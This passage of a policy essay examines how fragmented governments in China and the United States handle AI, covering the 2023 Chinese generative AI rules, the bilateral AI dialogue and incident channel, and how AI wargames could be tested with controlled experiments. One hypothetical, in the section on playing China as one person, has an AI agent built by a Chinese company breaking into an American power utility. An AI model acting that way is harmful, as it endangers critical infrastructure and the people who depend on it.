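Senior leaders above the ministries also divide responsibility for AI. Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, oversees the CAC through a party commission. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees planning and science, while Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry. He Lifeng, also a vice premier, leads trade negotiations with the United States, and his network of allies gives him influence inside the NDRC even though Ding formally oversees it. If the CAC and the industry ministry disagree, the first person up the hierarchy with clear authority over both may well be Xi.

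None of these bodies both specialises in testing frontier models and has authority over them. Washington has a similar gap between expertise and authority. China's closest thing to an official list of frontier risks is the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of human control.

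### How the 2023 rules changed in 93 days

A list of responsibilities shows only who could object to a policy. China's rules on generative AI give a better view of whether anyone did, because the government published both a draft and a final version. The CAC issued the draft alone on 11 April 2023. On 13 July, it published the final rules jointly with six other bodies: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

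| | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
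| Penalties | Include fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Rely mainly on existing laws |

Language models sometimes invent facts, so no company could have met the draft's accuracy requirement. The final version instead requires companies to try to be accurate. Bargaining would produce this change if a regulator that cares about information control needed the signatures of ministries that care about growth.

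But the top leadership had also intervened. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for China to take the development of general-purpose AI seriously while guarding against its risks. The ministries may have followed that signal. Or the CAC may have changed its mind because Chinese scholars and companies openly criticised the draft, on which it had invited public comments. The two texts don't show who asked for which change.

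Whatever the cause, seven bodies reached agreement in 93 days, slightly less time than Washington took to reopen sales of one Nvidia chip. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and argues that they did not dramatically slow innovation. In earlier work for the Carnegie Endowment, he described Chinese AI rules as passing through a funnel with several layers. Xi and party ideology are one layer, while scholars, companies and the bureaucracy shape much of the detail.

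The same Nvidia chip, the H20, provides a second, less clear piece of evidence. On 31 July 2025, 17 days after Nvidia announced that sales could resume, the CAC summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that, more than a year later, the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not reaching Chinese buyers. The internet regulator's obstruction of a sale linked to a trade deal could reflect bureaucratic friction, but it would also be consistent with a plan, agreed across the government, to welcome the concession and then push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips.

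### Does Xi settle everything that matters?

Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about the 1980s, when several senior leaders shared power. Xi has since made himself head of the party commissions for cyberspace, national security and the military. A sceptic could accept everything in the table above and still argue that the ministries' disputes matter little, because Xi can end any of them.

Asia Society's own account partly supports the sceptic. It describes the system as "fragmented by design", with Xi balancing the portfolios of senior leaders instead of giving one of them the whole AI agenda. If so, the overlap is a way for Xi to keep control, because no subordinate can become too powerful and disputes have to come up to him.

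That is close to Krasner's argument about American presidents and has the same weakness, which is that a leader's attention is limited. Xi can decide that AI must stay under human control, but he is unlikely to decide how many failed safety tests should trigger a warning to Washington. He also depends on others for information. Because the CAC is under Cai, its warnings about AI probably reach Xi quickly, while an equally serious warning from a university laboratory might not.

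Outsiders can check very little of this. Within days of the cancelled signing ceremony in May 2026, American reporters had an account of Sacks's phone call to Trump. Nobody publishes comparable accounts of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. Analysts work from job titles, careers and official texts, so Asia Society often writes that something "appears" to be so or that a committee "reportedly" exists. Cai and Ding oversee different agencies, but that doesn't show that they disagree about AI.

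This also biases any comparison between the two governments. If both had internal disputes equally often, Washington would still look much more divided than Beijing, because its disputes reach the newspapers.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments sent different kinds of officials to their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. China sent officials from the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania. Neither delegation's leaders came from an organisation that tests frontier models.

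In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to mid-2026. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US president. Asia Society mainly blames the delegations, which it says lacked enough technical skill and authority. A simpler explanation is that the new administration dropped its predecessor's project and eliminated the State Department envoy's job.

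Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Beijing listed the new dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. But in an interview reported in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent promised a protocol on AI safety and said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead".

The AI talks then moved from diplomats to economic officials. Bessent met He Lifeng in New York in September, and officials discussed a channel for raising AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the trade negotiations. The foreign ministry had used similar words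 for the Geneva talks two years earlier.

This arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks because Bessent and He both have direct access to their presidents. But the Treasury has little background in AI, and He Lifeng does not oversee the CAC, the industry ministry or the security services. Neither man can order the people who test models to keep a promise he takes to his president.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the leaders formally set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which give the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November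 2026".

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

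Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, but Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced whether the November round had taken place. Officials may have held it quietly, or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

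### Too little capacity or too little trust?

Asia Society argues that weak institutions are the more immediate obstacle. It cites Paul Triolo, a fellow at its China centre, who expects overlapping agencies and mandates to complicate the dialogue on both sides. Leaders can endorse cooperation, but without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, their endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process". The incident channel fits this description so far. Both presidents approved it, but months later nobody had publicly explained how it would work.

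Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and claims only that poor bureaucratic capacity explains why cooperation can fail even when leaders want it.

Sheehan emphasizes the rivalry between the two countries. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that each country will make the most important decisions internally, out of national and political self-interest. He recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks in its own interest, and the two would exchange threat warnings and testing methods where this makes models much safer and only slightly more capable. He considers trust both unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials couldn't take a Chinese promise at face value, but they could often tell from a long conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk.

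He also rejects any trade of Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls. In the earlier inspection example, however, chips persuaded China's security ministry to accept more inspections. The two cases differ in what China would be offering. An inspector can count how many training runs a country opens, but careful safety research is much harder to verify, and a laboratory that does it only as a concession can do it superficially.

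The history of the talks fits both explanations, which makes it hard to choose between them. Asia Society's argument would predict success on agreements that need no testing agency, and Sheehan's would predict it on agreements that don't require either side to give up anything it wants. The Lima statement meets both descriptions. The missing definition of an incident could reflect a lack of staff or a fear of revealing too much. The June 2026 executive order makes the American test for the most powerful cyber-capable models classified, so American officials, however well organised, could struggle to tell China which capabilities worry them.

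A divided Washington can still cooperate on AI testing with a country it trusts. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and Britain's AI Safety Institute jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, even though the American institute had no authority over those releases. This suggests that American fragmentation is not the main barrier to cooperation with China. It leaves open how much China's fragmentation matters, because Britain had a government institute with its own testers, while China has a network whose members test separately.

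Mistrust also makes the shortage of capacity worse. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's best-known centres of AI expertise, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner. When Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, officials in Washington may take this as a request for American technology. For now, much of the detailed discussion takes place in unofficial dialogues between experts at think tanks and universities, which Ruwitch (2026) describes in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. These experts can build the technical understanding that the official talks lack, but they can't commit either government to anything.

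### Playing China as one person

Each government also seems inclined to see the other as more united than itself. Asia Society warns that cooperation between Washington and leading AI companies reinforces a belief in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the American national-security state. Yet in 2026 the Department of War was removing one of those companies' products from its systems. Western players who portray China as a unified actor may be making the same mistake about China.

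The players in Intelligence Rising who merged China's government with its technology company assumed that Chinese firms obey the government, but there is at least one counterexample. China created a National Data Administration in 2023, partly to open up data that large technology firms keep to themselves, and the agency's early attempts to list companies' data reportedly met resistance. The dispute was about commercially valuable data in ordinary times, so it doesn't show that a company would defy Xi in a crisis.

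One player can reasonably stand for China when the question is whether Xi would accept a summit offer, but this simplification is much less safe for the work that follows. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent built by a Chinese company breaks into an American power utility, and Washington uses the new channel to ask what happened. A lone player can answer for China within a minute. In practice, the company might have told the police, the CAC or nobody, and if trade officials run the channel, they might first learn of the break-in from the Americans.

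Giving China several players would restore that delay. A Western designer can reasonably guess that the public security ministry would hear about the break-in before the trade negotiators did, but would find it much harder to guess what the ministry would want to do about it.

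## Which patterns from the games match the record, and how could the rest be tested?

The table compares six of the patterns from the exercises with what Washington and Beijing have done.

| Pattern in the exercises | What happened | Where the pattern came from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments react to AI instead of acting early | President Trump signed an order on model testing 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos | Rules and players in Intelligence Rising, scenario text in RAND's games | Matches |
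| A change of president undoes AI strategy | The US–Chinese talks that began in Geneva under Biden did not continue under Trump | Dice decided when power changed, and players decided what the new president did | Matches |
| AI companies and the military clash over weapons | The Department of War ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products after a dispute over contract terms | Mostly players | Matches |
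| American institutions resist nationalising AI companies | The government restricted AI companies, but the main disputes did not involve taking one over | Rules, which required an extra check | Cannot be judged |
| China acts as a single player | Chinese technology firms reportedly resisted a state agency's attempts to list their data | Players who merged two teams, and scenario text | Conflicts on routine policy |
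| Officials want to bypass normal procedures | The commerce secretary restricted Fable 5 by letter three days after its release | Players, facing a 12-month deadline in the scenario | Cannot be judged |

The three patterns match the record only in part. Governments in Intelligence Rising were slow as well as reactive, but Washington made most of the decisions examined earlier within three weeks. It also reversed several of them under the same president, so a strategy can collapse without an election. Companies in the game often agreed to work on autonomous weapons in return for government resources, but Anthropic refused the new terms and went to court.

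We can't judge the claim about nationalisation until a government attempts it, because Congress and the courts have had nothing to resist. The Fable 5 letter looks like the kind of shortcut some RAND players wanted, but the commerce secretary probably had the legal power to send it, so he may not have bypassed anything. The conclusion about China is based on a single commercial dispute, and the Chinese government could still act in unison in a crisis.

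### Why some matches are weak evidence

Anyone who designs a game about American politics knows that presidents face elections and that their successors often change course. Good and bad games would probably both include these features, so both would match the record on these points.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a game represents governments well. If good and bad games are both 90 percent likely to show elections disrupting policy, a match with the record leaves the observer at 50 percent. Now suppose the designers leave the outcome to the players, and a good game is 80 percent likely to show the pattern while a bad one is 40 percent likely to. A match should then raise the observer's confidence to 67 percent (0.8 divided by the sum of 0.8 and 0.4).

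Reactive policy is close to the first case. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND started its series partly because its researchers expected US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and specific incidents. Each game therefore opens with a crisis that the government failed to prevent, so the players can respond to it well or badly but can't act before it.

The clash between companies and the military is closer to the second case, since players decided whether to cooperate. But the players may have been recalling a real dispute rather than predicting one. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and many people who follow AI policy know about it.

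Vague patterns also match the record too easily. "Governments react" would fit almost any government and any new technology. A prediction that the Pentagon would cut off a supplier within a week of a missed deadline, while other officials sought more of the supplier's technology, could easily have been wrong, so a match would have been much stronger evidence.

Designers can also favour a result unintentionally, or because a sponsor is paying for it. An article in Lawfare warns that, in the worst case, a wargame could drift towards an outcome its sponsor wants in order to justify a programme. It recommends controlled experiments, in which organisers run two versions of a game that differ in one respect.

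### Has anyone run the comparison?

No published AI exercise appears to have compared a unified government with a divided one in the same scenario. Changing one condition between otherwise similar games is a well-established method. An article in War on the Rocks describes nearly identical wargames, run simultaneously, in which some players learned that an enemy had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) argue for repeating wargames under controlled conditions, so that researchers can use the results to answer broader questions about how people behave in crises.

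The closest AI example is the US–China crisis game that Lamparth and colleagues ran with both experts and language models. They randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon, its crew's training and China's posture, but all 214 experts played in teams. With the language models, they also varied whether the model stated the team's actions directly or first wrote out a discussion among its members. Writing out the discussion changed how aggressive the response was and how many actions it included. However, the simulated members barely disagreed, so the difference can't be attributed to bureaucratic friction.

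Roberts, in *Simulating Three Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models with 13 Days*, came closer to the right structure with a board game about the Cuban missile crisis. Students played it first under the normal rules, which resemble Allison's rational actor model, and then under rules for each of his other two models. In the governmental politics version, the Navy's players scored points if the president chose a quarantine, and the Air Force's players scored if he chose an air strike. The whole class earned extra credit if the United States won, but the department with the most points earned a further reward. Students lobbied the president, falsely accused each other of misunderstanding the rules and stood in the way of rivals' conversations.

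But Roberts was testing a teaching method, so he compared the enjoyment and quiz scores of 18 students who had played the games with those of 14 who had mostly had lectures. He did not compare the decisions that students made under the three sets of rules. That comparison would also have been hard to interpret, because students played the Soviet side in the first version and Roberts played it in the other two.

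### The missing experiment

The earlier negotiation over inspecting AI training runs would be a suitable scenario. Six people play the American government, and a fixed script determines China's offers and replies so that every group faces the same opponent. The game ends when the two sides sign an agreement, or after six turns without one. The organisers randomly assign each group to a version of the game.

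In the single-actor version, all six players receive the same sheet, with one ranking of outcomes. In the divided version, they hold different offices. Half of the divided groups receive sheets that list only each office's responsibilities, and the other half receive sheets that also state conflicting goals, such as protecting trade secrets or catching Chinese violations. All players in both versions get the same facts about the scenario, because a team might otherwise fail just by not sharing information.

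The organisers also vary who has the last word. In about half the games of each type, a leader can overrule the other five players. In the rest, all six must agree. With 194 games, the groups could divide like this:

| American team | Leader can overrule | Everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set of goals | 49 | 48 |
| Separate offices, no conflicting goals stated | 24 | 24 |
| Separate offices, conflicting goals stated | 24 | 25 |

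The teams need to be the same size because adding people can itself cause delay. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports experiments in which first proposals failed more often in larger groups and when everyone had to agree. Comparing one president with a cabinet of six would not separate the effect of having more people from the effect of giving them different jobs.

The single-actor teams also need both decision rules, because a voting rule can affect a negotiation even when nobody represents a rival department. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) studied teams whose members had nearly the same interests, and varied the teams' size and voting rules. According to an earlier version, *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, a voting rule can make a team bluff more or less than the standard theory predicts, depending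 on the payoffs.

If agreements became rarer only in teams whose role sheets stated conflicting goals, the sceptic's argument about role sheets would look right. If they became similarly rare in teams given only job titles, that would suggest that players bring their own ideas of what each department wants. If they became rarer in every type of team that needed unanimity, including those with shared goals, the unanimity rule would be the likely cause. These results would show which part of the exercise produced the friction, but they would not prove that real departments behave the same way.

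A facilitator who expects divided governments to fail can make that outcome more likely, for instance by ruling that news of a fragile compromise has leaked. The person who rules on actions should therefore not know the hypothesis and preferably not see the teams. One person could host the session and send the teams' written orders, with job titles removed, to an adjudicator in another room.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much such rulings vary when an AI makes them. He took 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise and had AI judges rule on them again, keeping every die roll the same. When a judge ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes if the rulebook set the starting difficulty, and 14 to 16 percent if the judge chose the difficulty itself. A panel of four judges overturned 40 of the rulebook's outcomes,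 but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out.

Those changes can still affect a conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a judge repeated its work. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than these judges, but either way, the experiment's organisers should start from fixed difficulties, record the reason for any change, and report how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

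The setting matters too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players were often more engaged in person than online, and that debate among teammates often led to more creative actions. If most of the divided teams met in person and most of the single-actor teams met online, we couldn't tell whether a difference between them came from the team structure or the setting.

### How many games it would take

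Suppose single-actor teams reach agreement in 60 percent of games and divided teams in 40 percent. The organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80 percent power. They also want no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of games needed in each arm, meaning each side of the comparison, is approximately:

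(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent limit, the 0.84 to the 80 percent power, and the 0.5 is the average agreement rate. The formula gives about 97 games per arm, or 194 in all. The total depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Fall in agreements | Games per arm | Total games |
|---|---|---|
| From 70% to 30% | 24 | 48 |
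| From 60% to 40% | 97 | 194 |
| From 60% to 50% | 388 | 776 |

By comparison, the study of Intelligence Rising covered 43 games, and RAND's early reports covered four to six runs each. A controlled experiment with 43 games split evenly between two arms would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 percent. Six runs are too few to detect any effect reliably. If they were split into two arms of three and three runs ended in agreement, all three would fall in the same arm by chance one time in ten.

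The 194 games would also test the leader's power to overrule, with 97 games on each side. The comparison between the two kinds of role sheet would be weaker, with only 48 games on one side and 49 on the other. It could reliably detect a fall of about 28 percentage points, such as from 64 to 36 percent.

With six new players in every game, the experiment would need 1,164 people, about twice as many as played the International Crisis War Game. At two hours each, that is 2,328 player hours, compared with the roughly 1,400 RAND had accumulated after 52 runs. This is a large project, but RAND has since reported hundreds of simulations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also note that simple decision games take only an hour or two and can move online with little loss of data quality.

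Controlled experiments on AI races already exist on a smaller scale. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, each against one opponent. The researchers had registered a prediction that raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent would make people more careful, but it did not. Further analysis suggested that people took more risks after their opponent did, or when they fell behind.

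Fernández Domingos and Han published their prediction in advance, so readers can distinguish the failed test from the patterns the researchers found afterwards. An experiment on divided governments also needs to publish its predictions in advance, because six people arguing for two hours will produce many patterns that researchers could pick from later. The AI race experiment shows that large numbers of people will play such games, but it doesn't show what a cabinet would do, because each side was a single person.

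### What cheaper tests could show

RAND could start with its existing notes. If notetakers recorded who made each argument, analysts could check whether the players who wanted to confront China were mostly playing defence officials. This could reveal a link between players' roles and their arguments, but it couldn't separate the effect of a role from the reason a player received it. Smith and colleagues say RAND may look for trends once it has enough runs of a scenario.

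The players acting as the defense and commerce secretaries could swap roles for a second game, which would separate the effect of the role from that of the player's own beliefs more directly. If the tougher line on China moves to the new defense secretary, the role probably matters more, and if it stays with the same person, their own beliefs probably do. Suppose 20 pairs swap, and the tougher line follows the role in 15 of them. If role and person mattered equally, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. The second game would need a different but comparable crisis, because people can keep believing what they argued in their first role.

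Another option is to add one office at a time. In the earlier example, where each office had a 0.7 chance of approving in a given turn, two offices would both approve 49 percent of the time and three would all approve 34 percent of the time. If adding the commerce secretary barely changes the number of agreements but adding an intelligence chief halves it, the intelligence chief's role should be examined more closely. Some games should instead add a player with no veto, to check whether the larger group, rather than the extra veto, causes the change.

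Organisers could also replay a documented decision. China's 2023 rules on generative AI suit this well. Players could act as the seven bodies that signed the rules and revise the published draft, and the organisers could then compare their changes with those in the final text. People who know Chinese ministries well would be the best players, but they might remember the final text, so the organisers would have to disguise the case as a rule about another technology.

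For a decision with three possible outcomes, a dozen groups would be enough to tell whether role-play beats guessing. If eight of the 12 chose the real outcome, guessing would produce a result at least that good less than 2 percent of the time. Like Green's experiments, this would test only the decision, not the arguments behind it.

Researchers could test the materials on language models before people use them, which might reveal an ambiguous rule or a role sheet that makes agreement impossible. The results would be poor evidence about governments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that its models behave like human decision-makers or states. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that models have shown less loss aversion than people and a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Both differences could distort a game in which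 an office must either accept a deal now or hold out for a better one.
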